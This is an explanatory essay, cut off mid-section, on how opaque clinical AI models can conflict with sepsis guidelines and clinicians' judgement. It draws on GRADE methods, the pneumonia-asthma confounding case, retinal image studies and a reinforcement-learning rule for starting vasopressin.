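# Opaque clinical AI and its conflicts with medical guidelines

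## How guidelines and clinicians reach a recommendation

Opaque clinical AI, also called black-box AI, is software that turns a patient's data into a diagnosis, risk estimate or treatment recommendation in a way that people cannot readily follow. For many of the same decisions, doctors already have clinical guidelines, which are recommendations that expert panels issue for defined groups of patients after reviewing the published evidence. The software and the guideline sometimes recommend different treatments. Suppose a man with a kidney infection arrives in an emergency department. He weighs 70 kg and has low blood pressure and high blood lactate, a sign that his tissues may lack oxygen. The panel behind the hospital's guideline suggests at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram within three hours, or 2.1 litres for him. The doctor examines him and agrees. The hospital's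 software, without displaying a reason, recommends half a litre followed by a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

The invented patient has sepsis, life-threatening organ failure due to infection. The fluid advice comes from *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline for adults with sepsis, which reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), a public list of all 129 statements in the guideline, rates the evidence for that advice as low certainty.

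A conflict occurs when a model's recommendation differs from the guideline's for the same patient, and a disagreement occurs when it differs from the treating clinician's own judgement. The man with the kidney infection is an example of both. His doctor could work through them if she had the panel's and the model's reasons as well as her own, where a reason is a consideration that counts for or against the choice and that another person can check. The panel published its reasons and the doctor can state hers, but the model provides none. It helps to know how good the panel's and the doctor's reasons are before faulting the model for this.

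### From a question to a graded statement

Most large guideline panels now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating evidence and turning it into advice. A panel starts by framing a question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) gives detailed guidance on this step. One of the sepsis panel's questions was, roughly, whether in adults with septic shock (sepsis in which the circulation fails), adding an intravenous beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart) to usual care changes the number of deaths, days in intensive care or days on vasopressors. The panel chose its outcomes before it saw the results, so nobody could pick the best-looking one afterwards.

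Reviewers then search for all the studies that fit the question and, where the studies are similar enough, pool them in a meta-analysis. The result is usually a risk ratio, the risk of the outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 0.80 for death means a fifth fewer deaths. The ratio is reported with a 95% confidence interval, loosely the range of values compatible with the data.

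The panel next rates the certainty of the evidence, meaning how far it can trust the estimated effect, as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies start at low because of confounding, which is distortion caused by an unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* gives five reasons to lower a rating: flaws in the studies, imprecise estimates, unexplained differences between studies, a mismatch between the question and the patients or treatments studied, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. A very large effect, or one that grows with the dose, can raise the rating.

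A guideline panel needs more than a certainty rating to make a recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) has the panel decide what patients value and the smallest difference they would care about, then weigh benefits against harms and burdens in that light. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary, and matter most when the panel takes the view of a whole population. The recommendation is strong if the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and conditional if the balance is less clear.

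The sepsis panel writes "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a conditional one. A strong recommendation means that nearly every patient in the situation should get the treatment, and a hospital can reasonably turn it into a performance target. For a conditional one, Prescott and colleagues expect that most patients would want the treatment but a substantial proportion would not. A statement passed if at least 75% of the eligible panellists voted and at least 80% of those voting agreed. New or updated statements could have up to three rounds of voting. The panel had 69 members from 23 countries, and a separate group of patients and relatives advised it.

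Strong recommendations usually rest on evidence of high or moderate certainty, because GRADE reserves them for such evidence outside special circumstances. But the sepsis panel strongly recommends giving antimicrobial drugs for septic shock immediately, ideally within an hour, on evidence of very low certainty. According to a Brazilian anaesthesia guideline, *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, a strong recommendation on weak evidence can make sense when there is a clear benefit, minimal risk, low cost or no safe alternative. A clinician who reads only the verb in a recommendation therefore learns how firmly the panel wants her to act, but very little about how certain the evidence is. The campaign's guideline for children, *Surviving sepsis campaign international guidelines for the management of sepsis* (2026), contains only three recommendations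 based on evidence of high or moderate certainty.

### Methylene blue and beta-blockers

Doctors normally give methylene blue for a disorder of haemoglobin. It also blocks enzymes that relax the blood vessels, so some intensive care doctors try it when septic shock resists the usual vasopressors. The panel added two small randomised trials to an existing review of six. Together, the eight trials gave a risk ratio for death of 0.79, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.03. The best estimate is therefore about a fifth fewer deaths, but the data also fit a slight increase, and the panel rated the certainty very low. It had moderate certainty that the drug shortens time on vasopressors by about a day. However, the largest trial had 90 patients and no longer-term mortality data, and other drugs that block one of the same enzymes had raised mortality.

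The panel found "insufficient evidence" to make a recommendation on methylene blue, and remarked that some patients with treatable disease may value a trial of it. When the panel polled its members, 69% said they never or almost never use the drug as a rescue treatment, 23% sometimes do, and the rest usually or almost always do. The published text is slightly inconsistent, because the rationale under the statement refers to a conditional recommendation for either using or not using the drug. On either reading, a model's output about methylene blue can disagree with a doctor but cannot conflict with the guideline.

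For beta-blockers, the panel had a meta-analysis of 12 trials with 1,170 patients, which found a risk ratio for death of 0.76 (interval 0.62 to 0.93). The apparent benefit was slightly larger than methylene blue's, and the interval excluded "no effect". The panel issued a conditional "suggest against", even though a reader who saw only the mortality figures would have expected a recommendation in favor.

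The panel noted that most of the trials were small and came from single hospitals, and that the certainty of the evidence on death was again very low. Beta-blockers probably reduce new fast heart rhythms but probably also add about a day on vasopressors. The panel judged both the desirable and undesirable effects to be trivial, and based its recommendation on moderate cost, uneven availability and the possible effect on health equity. It also called for a large multicentre trial.

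"Trivial" is an odd word for what may be a quarter fewer deaths. The likely defence is that an estimate of very low certainty hardly counts as an effect yet, but then it is not obvious why similar mortality figures for methylene blue led to no recommendation instead of a negative one. The direction of the vasopressor effect is probably part of the explanation. Outsiders can raise these objections only because the trials, numbers, ratings and grounds are published. The panel also published dissent within its ranks. It suggested measuring blood pressure either through a catheter in an artery or with a cuff, but recorded that several members felt strongly that mismatched readings should favour the catheter. The judgement itself remains less open, because people decide whether an effect is trivial and readers cannot recompute that decision, even though a flow chart governs which type of statement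 the panel issues.

### Averages, thresholds and old editions

All this openness concerns evidence about groups. A pooled risk ratio describes the average effect among the patients in the trials, and the effect on the man in the emergency department may differ. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical treatment with a risk ratio of 0.67 for all patients. If 30 of 100 patients would have the outcome without treatment, the treatment prevents it in about ten of them, but if only three would, it prevents it in about one. Panels sometimes account for this by making different recommendations for high-risk and low-risk patients.

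Guideline panels deliberately divide patients into only a few subgroups. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues want reviewers to test ideally three or fewer subgroup hypotheses, each specified in advance with a predicted direction, because a longer list would turn up differences by chance. They also hold that relative treatment effects seldom vary between old and young or between sicker and less sick patients. The dispute over clinical AI depends partly on whether they are right. If they are, a model that tailors treatment to dozens of variables will mostly be fitting noise, beyond what the patient's baseline risk already shows. But if treatment effects vary with combinations of features that no panel would think to test, a model might find differences that the averages hide.

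The sepsis panel had to weigh conflicting evidence on oxygen targets. Ten trials with 24,022 patients showed little or no difference in deaths between higher and lower targets. A separate analysis that estimated effects for individual patients linked sepsis with benefit from higher targets. Prescott and colleagues noted that this analysis was retrospective and included few patients with sepsis, and suggested either target depending on the patient and the available resources. A trial that aims to enrol 40,000 patients may settle the question.

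Guidelines also use few variables and cut them at round numbers. The panel recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, but suggests a range of 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. The age cut-off is there because staff can remember it and a hospital can audit it, not because the circulation changes abruptly at 65. The panel itself allows a margin of about 5 mm Hg around the target. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* describes the current advice on steroids as an "eligibility boundary", meaning that it identifies the patients for whom a doctor may consider the drug but not which of them will benefit.

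Guidelines can also be out of date. The campaign's 2026 edition for adults, the first since 2021, was already missing a relevant trial when it came out. That trial, of 1,467 patients with septic shock, tested a protocol that guides treatment by capillary refill time, the seconds it takes for colour to return to pressed skin. Patients did better than under usual care on a combined measure of death, time on life support and hospital stay. The result appeared after the panel had finalised its text, so the panel relied on two earlier trials with 233 patients and rated the evidence as low certainty. National guidelines can lag further. According to *The evolution of sepsis care*, the German guideline of 2025 uses the 2021 international edition, since replaced, as its reference.

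Guidelines can also reverse their advice between editions. *Hyperoncotic Albumin (20%) Versus Crystalloids for Mortality in Adults with Sepsis*, a meta-analysis of trials of a blood protein that doctors add to intravenous fluid, notes that the 2026 panel reversed the weak 2021 recommendation to use albumin. The 2021 advice covered patients who had already received large volumes of fluid, but the 2026 remark still allows albumin for them. The same model giving albumin to the same patient would have followed the recommendation in 2025 but would rely on the exception in 2026.

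Finally, trials support confident recommendations only for patients like those enrolled. When the panel compared two vasopressors for patients with septic shock and a weakened heart, it found no trials in such patients. All the trials behind its advice on lying face down while awake, to improve oxygen levels, enrolled patients with COVID-19. Most research on fluids comes from well-equipped hospitals, but a trial in Zambia tested an early fluid protocol in patients with sepsis and low blood pressure. The protocol group received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, against 2.0 litres under standard care, and 48.1% of its patients died in hospital, against 33%. *External validity limitations of randomized trials cited in adult critical care*, a systematic review of guidelines from 2015 to 2020, recommends caution whenever a patient differs from the trial populations.

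### How clinicians reason

The clinician has to notice that the patient differs. An experienced doctor often recognises sepsis before she could list the evidence for it. A patient with ashen skin, fast breathing and muddled answers resembles others she has treated, and the diagnosis comes to mind within seconds. When the signs are less familiar, she works more slowly. She compares a few explanations, considers what each would predict, and orders the test that distinguishes them. The man with the kidney infection might have a failing heart, which also lowers blood pressure. An ultrasound scan showing a vigorous heartbeat would count against that explanation.

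Guidelines depend on this work more than their wording suggests. Prescott and colleagues ask clinicians to diagnose sepsis by an overall assessment and to class it as definite, probable, possible or unlikely, and their advice depends on the class. For probable sepsis without shock, the panel recommends antimicrobials, ideally within an hour. For possible sepsis without shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, then antimicrobials within three hours if the concern persists. No instrument measures the difference between "probable" and "possible". Some apparent conflicts between a model and a guideline may therefore be disagreements between the model and the doctor about the diagnosis.

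Experts also depart from guidelines. Suppose the scan shows that the man does have severe heart failure. The doctor might give one litre instead of 2.1 and write in the notes that his heart could not cope with more. The guideline allows this, because its fluid advice is conditional and the panel tells clinicians in a remark to consider the individual patient when they choose the volume. A colleague can check her reason by looking at the scan, and can also accept the scan but dispute that it justifies so little fluid.

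Such reasons are not a reliable record of her thinking. A doctor who recognises a problem quickly can report little of how she did it, and may find her reason only when someone asks for it. Perhaps she held back because a patient last week ended up with fluid in the lungs, and she thought of this patient's heart failure only as she wrote the note. She could be sincere and still wrong about why she held back. Experts also differ from one another, as much because of local habit as because of their patients. Among the sepsis panellists, 62.7% use an arterial catheter to monitor blood pressure in septic shock, and the others routinely manage without one. About a third use midodrine, a tablet that raises blood pressure, although their own panel found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against it.

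A reason that the doctor assembled afterwards is still worth having, because others can check whether the man has heart failure and doctors can debate whether heart failure calls for less fluid, whatever first prompted her decision. But the reason doesn't guarantee that she will decide the next case the same way.

### Where a model can differ

A model's recommendation may contradict the guideline but match the clinician's judgment. In the version with heart failure, the doctor wants to give less fluid than the panel suggests, and the model also recommends less. She has her own reason, which doesn't depend on the model. The danger is that she counts the model's output as a second opinion when the model may have learned to recommend less fluid from the records of doctors like her. She also has to explain the departure from the guideline to colleagues, and possibly to a court that takes the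 guideline as evidence of proper care.

The model may also agree with the guideline but contradict the clinician, as when a doctor orders half a litre of fluid out of caution and the software recommends 2.1 litres. Opacity does the least harm here, because the guideline panel has published reasons for the same advice and the doctor can check whether they fit her patient.

The case at the start is the hard one because neither the guideline nor the doctor's examination supports the model's half a litre. The model may have picked up a real signal in the data that nobody else considered, or it may have made a mistake, and the doctor at the bedside cannot tell which. How much the guideline should count against the model depends on the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence. The fluid advice is a conditional suggestion based on low-certainty evidence, so it gives much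 less reason to dismiss a contrary output than a strong recommendation based on high-certainty evidence would.

The form of a conflict depends on the type of software. A risk predictor estimates a probability, such as a ward patient's chance of developing sepsis, and can conflict with a guideline only once someone sets the probability at which staff must act. An image or signal reader turns a scan or a heart tracing into a finding, which may contradict the test or cut-off that the guideline relies on. A treatment recommender proposes an action, such as a dose of fluid or when to start the vasopressor vasopressin, so it can contradict a recommendation directly. A language model, which generates text in reply to text, can do any of this in fluent prose and also give reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

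## How a trained model weighs the same patient data

The doctor can examine the man with the kidney infection and ask him questions, but the hospital's software works only from his record. Each entry in the record becomes a number, called an input, such as his age, his blood pressure, his lactate, or a 1 or a 0 for whether he has diabetes. The model combines the inputs into a score using weights, which are numbers that set how much each input counts. A cut-off then turns the score into advice, such as "treat" or "do not treat".

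A training program sets the model's weights using the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. It compares the model's output with what happened to each patient and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, usually over many rounds. Developers then test the finished model on patients they kept out of training. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, 10.86% of whom died. They trained models on 9,847 of these patients to predict death and tested the models on the other 4,352. Each record had 46 inputs, including age, breathing rate and chest X-ray findings.

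Encoding patient data as numbers changes the information before a model weighs it. In the pneumonia records, a 0 stood for any measurement that staff had not taken or had assumed to be normal. As a result, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The same happened with blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. One of the models assigned a lower risk to patients without a measurement, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. So the model was partly using the doctors' impression of the patient, as reflected in their decision not to test. No guideline would treat the absence of a test as evidence that a patient is safe.

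### Two findings and one formula

An invented example shows how a model and a guideline can use identical facts and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that a disease has two relevant findings, A and B, and that each is either present (1) or absent (0). The guideline uses a points score, with one point for each finding, and advises treatment at two points. A model trained on past patients estimates the risk of a serious complication with this formula:

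log-odds = −3 + A + B − 2.5AB

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Many models work in log-odds because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A log-odds value x converts back to a probability through the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x). Suppose also that the hospital treats anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 10%.

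| Findings present | Points | Guideline's advice | Log-odds | Estimated risk | Model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Do not treat | −3 | 4.7% | Do not treat |
| A only, or B only | 1 | Do not treat | −2 | 11.9% | Treat |
| Both | 2 | Treat | −3.5 | 2.9% | Do not treat |

The patient with the highest points score gets the model's lowest ranking, and the two methods lead to opposite advice for every patient with at least one finding.

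The last term of the formula, −2.5AB, causes the reversal. It is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another, and it applies only when both findings are present. Finding A raises the risk of the complication in a patient without B, multiplying the odds by about 2.7, but lowers it in a patient with B, dividing the odds by about 4.5. A score that only adds the effects of separate findings cannot represent this. If a panel knew the true risks for patients with neither finding or just one, and added the effects, it would estimate the risk for a patient with both at 26.9%, about nine times the model's estimate.

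Interactions like this occur in real data. In the pneumonia records, the risk of death rose with age among patients without cancer, as expected, but among those with cancer it was highest in the youngest and declined with age. Caruana and colleagues think this is probably because childhood and adult cancers differ.

Somebody has to choose the cut-off separately from the formula. A cut-off of 10% makes sense if failing to treat a patient who needed it is nine times as bad as treating one who did not. If the hospital thought missed cases were much worse than that and lowered the cut-off to 2%, the model would recommend treating everybody. Its recommendations would then match the guideline for the patient with both findings and conflict with it for all the others, even though the weights had not changed.

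A doctor can work through a formula with two findings by hand, but twenty inputs have 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, and the 46 inputs in the pneumonia records have 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept their model readable by including only ten interactions, each between two inputs, so that they could draw each one as a coloured grid. Most black-box models have no such restriction. Neural networks and collections of hundreds of decision trees can use interactions among any number of inputs, and there is no list of the ones they use.

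Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways. Even a large set of records contains no example of most of these combinations, so the model has to extrapolate from patients who match in some respects. Guideline methodologists limit their subgroups because of this danger, whereas model developers mostly rely on testing the model on patients held out of training. That test shows whether the predictions are good overall, but it can't confirm that the model has any particular interaction right, especially one that affects only a handful of patients.

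### Features that nobody chose

People decided that findings A and B were worth recording. Nobody makes that choice for a scan or a heart tracing. A neural network receives the brightness of each pixel or the voltage at successive moments, values that individually mean nothing to a doctor, and builds its own features from them.

It does this with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and in a common design passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. One such unit is enough to reproduce the invented model. If it computes A + B − 1, it passes on 1 when both findings are present and 0 otherwise, and a weight of −2.5 on that output gives the interaction exactly. Training can arrive at this combination by reducing the error, without anyone suggesting it. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* describes an image network in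 which early layers respond to pixels, middle layers respond to things like corners and contrasts, and final layers combine these into a judgement about the whole picture. The features in between have no names, and some may not correspond to any medical term.

The best-known example is *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018), which trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell a patient's sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, meaning that, given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, they would tell which was which 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) noted that clinicians were unaware of any differences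 between male and female retinas that would allow this. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) cite tests in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance.

Predicting a patient's sex from a retinal photograph is a good test because the answer is already in the record. Anyone can confirm that the network has detected something real, even if they can't say what. A clinician at the bedside can't check a recommendation to give half a litre of fluid in the same way.

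Later studies confirmed the effect, though mostly with lower scores. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of eye patients. Delavari and colleagues reached 0.75 in people with diabetic eye disease, using 2,071 training images compared with nearly 1.8 million for Poplin's group. The smaller training set probably explains part of the gap, and diseased eyes may explain some of the rest. Korot's network correctly classified 86.5% of photographs similar to its training data, 78.6% at another centre, and 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, which provides sharp central vision.

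Researchers have also tried to identify the features the networks use. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe a conventional statistical model that uses 42 measurements people defined in advance. It identified sex correctly in 80.4% of people over 40. On average, the women had more oval optic discs (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), blood vessels closer to the fovea, and a greener tint around the disc. Yamashita and colleagues still call the features behind the networks' predictions elusive, and they compare their 80.4% unfavourably with 97% for AI. But the 97% appears to be the AUC from 2018, which is not a percentage of correct answers. Korot's 86.5% is a fairer comparison, although it comes from different eyes. By that standard, the predefined measurements achieve most of the network's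 accuracy.

People and software can reach the same correct answer from entirely different features of an image, as *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), a study of spinal fractures on X-rays, points out. Agreement between a doctor and a model on a hundred cases therefore gives less assurance about the next case than agreement between two doctors trained to look for the same signs.

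### Secrecy, training and complexity

A doctor may be unable to follow a model because its workings are kept secret, because the doctor lacks technical training, or because of the way machine learning works at scale. *How the machine thinks* distinguishes these three sources of opacity in systems such as credit scoring and spam filters. The distinction is useful in medicine because each source calls for a different remedy.

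Suppose a company sold the A-and-B model but kept the formula secret. Doctors would not know why a patient with both findings came out at 2.9%, although the explanation fits on one line. Publishing the formula would solve this, and a confidential inspection by a regulator would help to some extent. If the formula were published, a doctor unfamiliar with log-odds still wouldn't understand the result at first, but a statistician could explain it to her in ten minutes.

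Neither remedy does much about complexity. A developer who has all the weights of an image network, along with the training data and the code, can recompute any output exactly, but she can't condense millions of multiplications into a reason that a colleague could dispute. Mishra attributes this to the number of variables in such models, which can far exceed what a human mind can track. In his view, the opacity is intrinsic, and removing it would require a different kind of model.

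However, size alone doesn't make a model opaque in this way. Caruana and colleagues built a second model that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. The model adds its terms together, so anyone can sort them by how much they contributed to one patient's prediction. Usually fewer than 100 matter. One patient had a predicted chance of readmission of 93%, and the largest contributions came from 40 inpatient visits in total, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor can check that against the notes and decide whether it makes sense. The paper shows only the top six terms for each of three patients, so the model is "intelligible" in the sense that people can look up any part of it, even if nobody has read all of it.

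Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. In the pneumonia data, the readable model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest, a widely used opaque method that combines many decision trees. For readmission, the readable model and the best opaque one both had an AUC of about 0.78. Mishra thinks simple models are unlikely to match opaque ones in tasks such as image classification, where designers would first have to understand what to measure. But *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) measured the shape and colour of blood vessels in rings around the optic disc and classified 91.1% of the photographs in one collection correctly, matching RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal photographs. A tie on a single collection is weak evidence for a general claim, but it suggests that a hospital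 shouldn't assume a good model has to be opaque.

### Why the advice differs

The model's opacity doesn't explain why it recommends half a litre when the guideline suggests 2.1 litres. The difference could have several causes, and the doctor would respond to them quite differently if she could tell which one applied.

The model may use variables that the guideline leaves out. The panel's figure depends on body weight and signs of poor circulation, while the model might also use the man's urine output since morning or a heart scan from two years ago. Or it may weigh the same variables differently. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided age into ten bands, such as 69–72 and 73–75. The readable model instead learned a curve in which risk was flat until about age 50, rose slowly until 66, and then climbed fast until 90. When the researchers replaced the learned curves with the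 experts' bands for all the continuous measurements, the AUC fell by about 0.01, a small but real loss in these data.

Developers can also train a model for a different goal from the one behind a guideline. A model trained only to minimise deaths would not account for the cost, availability and fairness behind the sepsis panel's advice on beta-blockers. In reinforcement learning, developers have to express the goal as a numerical reward, and the algorithm searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. A different reward can therefore lead to different treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the pneumonia model good for a health insurer but in need of repair before anybody uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, while a doctor wants to know what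 will happen if she changes that care.

Sometimes a model has been trained on a different patient population from the one it is used on. Korot's network lost about eight percentage points of accuracy at a different centre, and Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, warn that a model's strong results in the patients used to develop it may deteriorate at other institutions, in other populations and on other scanners. Guidelines have the same weakness, since the patients in the trials behind them may also differ from the patient being treated. If the man with the kidney infection resembles the trial patients more than the patients in the training records, that favours the guideline, and the reverse favours the model.

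A model and a guideline can also disagree because one reflects newer data. A developer could in principle retrain a model on recent records long before a panel issues its next edition. But the model can just as easily be the one that is out of date. Software trained on records from 2022 would have learned from doctors working under the 2021 advice on albumin, and without retraining it would keep reproducing their decisions after the panel changed that advice.

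Other patterns hold in the training data but shouldn't guide treatment. A spurious pattern has nothing to do with the disease. The study of vessels in rings found signs that pretrained image models respond to the scale of the retina in a photograph and its position in the frame, which depend on how someone took the picture. If a clinic for severe cases used a camera with a closer view, a network could learn that a larger retina in the image means severe disease, a pattern that would hold only until the clinic changed cameras. A confounded pattern is harder to dismiss because it reflects something that really happened to patients but wasn't recorded, often the treatment they received.

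Finally, the record may lack a decisive fact. The man may have told his doctor that he doesn't want intensive care, where patients on vasopressors usually go, but nobody recorded it. Mishra describes a related worry in the literature, that an opaque model may have built-in priorities, such as survival over comfort, that neither doctor nor patient can inspect. With a language model, the doctor could at least add the man's wishes to her question.

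The screen shows the same advice, half a litre, whatever the reason for the conflict. If the conflict arose because the model didn't account for the patient's wishes, the doctor can set the advice aside without deciding whether the model's prediction was good. But if the model used a variable she had overlooked, she ought to reconsider. Feature attribution, which lists the influential inputs, might show that lactate counted heavily for this patient, but not whether it did so for a good reason.

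### Asthma and pneumonia

An instructive example of a confounded pattern comes from the project that first produced the pneumonia records. In the mid-1990s, several institutions worked together to test whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models available. On one set of records their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs.

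Another team was training a less accurate system that produced written rules from the same kind of data. One rule stated that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. According to Caruana's own account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors replied that it was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia were usually admitted to hospital immediately, often directly into intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

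Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they get intensive care, 25% would die at home, and the average for all patients in the records is 11%. A model that learns from the records will put an asthmatic's risk at about 5%, which is correct under usual care. But the project wanted to use the prediction to choose the care. An asthmatic with a predicted risk of 5% would look like a good candidate for going home, where the risk is 25%. The records don't show this higher risk because doctors had been careful not to send asthmatics home.

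Now suppose that a drug many asthmatics take had protected them against severe pneumonia. Asthmatics would again have died less often, and the model would have learned the same negative weight for asthma. The weight would then have been a discovery that correctly contradicted the textbooks, and some asthmatics could safely have stayed at home. Nothing in the model's output would distinguish this case from the real one. Testing on held-out patients wouldn't help either, because they came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would probably have scored slightly worse on these records.

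The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. Nobody had found the asthma pattern in the networks, but the team reasoned that if the rule system had learned it from the data, the networks certainly had too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as leaving out the asthma input or retraining without asthmatics. They were worried about the patterns they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially vigorous care, for example, a network might class pregnancy as protective, and no one would have thought to check. They chose logistic regression for the next stage. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could see and change.

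In the readable model that Caruana and colleagues built two decades later, asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier or more aggressively, and they recommend investigating before anyone removes the terms from the model. The model also showed small jumps in risk at about ages 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change in health insurance. The researchers suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or may be an artefact.

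Reading the model therefore raised a good question, but only people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics could answer it, and even their answer was an informed guess. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, offers a second explanation, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. If intensive care accounts for the low death rate, sending asthmatics home would be dangerous, but if some of them arrive at an earlier and milder stage, part of their lower risk is genuine and the model is partly right. Caruana and colleagues hold that asthmatics are at much higher risk outside hospital, but they give no figure, and they note that randomising patients to find out would usually be unethical.

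The asthma rule was also easy to catch, because every doctor at the meeting knew that it looked wrong. A rule that assigns lower risk to people with a history of chest pain is less jarring, and a busy clinician might accept it. If the pattern had involved an unnamed feature that a network had built from a chest X-ray, there would have been no rule to show the doctors.

Even a pattern that everyone recognises as an error can be hard to correct. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a term shifts the terms correlated with it, so if developers delete the asthma input and retrain, related inputs such as wheezing may take over some of its effect. They suggest setting the asthma term to zero in the finished model, or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the experts can't work out from the records how far to raise it, because nearly all the asthmatics in them received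 care that lowered their risk of dying.

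## A learned rule and the sepsis guideline on when to start vasopressin

The pneumonia models predicted deaths and left treatment decisions to people. A treatment recommender also suggests what to do, but it usually has to learn from the same kind of records, in which doctors had already chosen which patients got which treatment. The most detailed example in sepsis care is the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). They used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start vasopressin, then tested it on records from 227 other hospitals. Patients whose treatment happened to match the rule were less likely to die.

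### Two drugs for low blood pressure

In septic shock, the circulation fails partly because the blood vessels relax, and 30% to 40% of patients die (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). Doctors give fluid and then norepinephrine, a vasopressor closely related to adrenaline. The 2026 sepsis guideline strongly recommends norepinephrine as the first choice, ahead of dopamine and adrenaline. But high doses have drawbacks, including fast heart rhythms and damage to the heart muscle.

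Vasopressin is a hormone that acts on blood vessels through different receptors than norepinephrine does. People in septic shock tend to have too little of their own, which is a biological reason to give it. Giving it also lets doctors use less norepinephrine, but vasopressin costs more and may reduce the blood supply to the fingers and toes.

The largest trial of the combination, VASST, randomised 778 patients to vasopressin or to more norepinephrine. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a gap that chance could easily explain. Among patients with milder shock, who were on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, death rates were 26.5% and 35.7%. For a 70 kg man, that cut-off is about 0.21 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min), the unit doctors normally use. But a test of whether vasopressin's effect depends on the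 severity of shock was inconclusive (P = 0.10). According to NEJM Clinician, patients in the vasopressin group started the study drug a mean of 11.9 hours after they qualified for the trial. VASST therefore did not settle whether starting vasopressin earlier or choosing patients better would save lives.

### Training the rule

Kalimouttou and colleagues trained their model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine. They divided each stay into one-hour steps, up to 120. A record ended sooner if the patient left intensive care or had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours. The patient's "state" in each hour consisted of 14 changing measurements, such as blood pressure, lactate and norepinephrine dose, along with fixed facts such as age and weight. The model's only decision each hour was whether to start vasopressin or wait. It did not choose the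 dose or when to stop.

The reward was a points system. According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's critical review of the study for intensive care doctors, a death subtracted 20 points and each hour of survival added one. A fall in the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24, added three. A fall in lactate, a fall in the norepinephrine dose, and a rise in mean arterial pressure from below 65 mm Hg to at least that level each added one.

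The researchers set the discount factor at 0.99 per hour, so a point that arrives in 24 hours is worth 0.79 of a point now, and one that arrives in 120 hours is worth 0.30.

The training method, fitted-Q iteration, estimates a number called Q for each action in each state. Q is the total of discounted points that a patient can expect after that action, provided that the best available choices follow. Training begins with a rough guess and improves it by repeatedly fitting the records to this equation:

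Q(state, action) = reward for this hour + 0.99 × the highest Q available in the next hour's state

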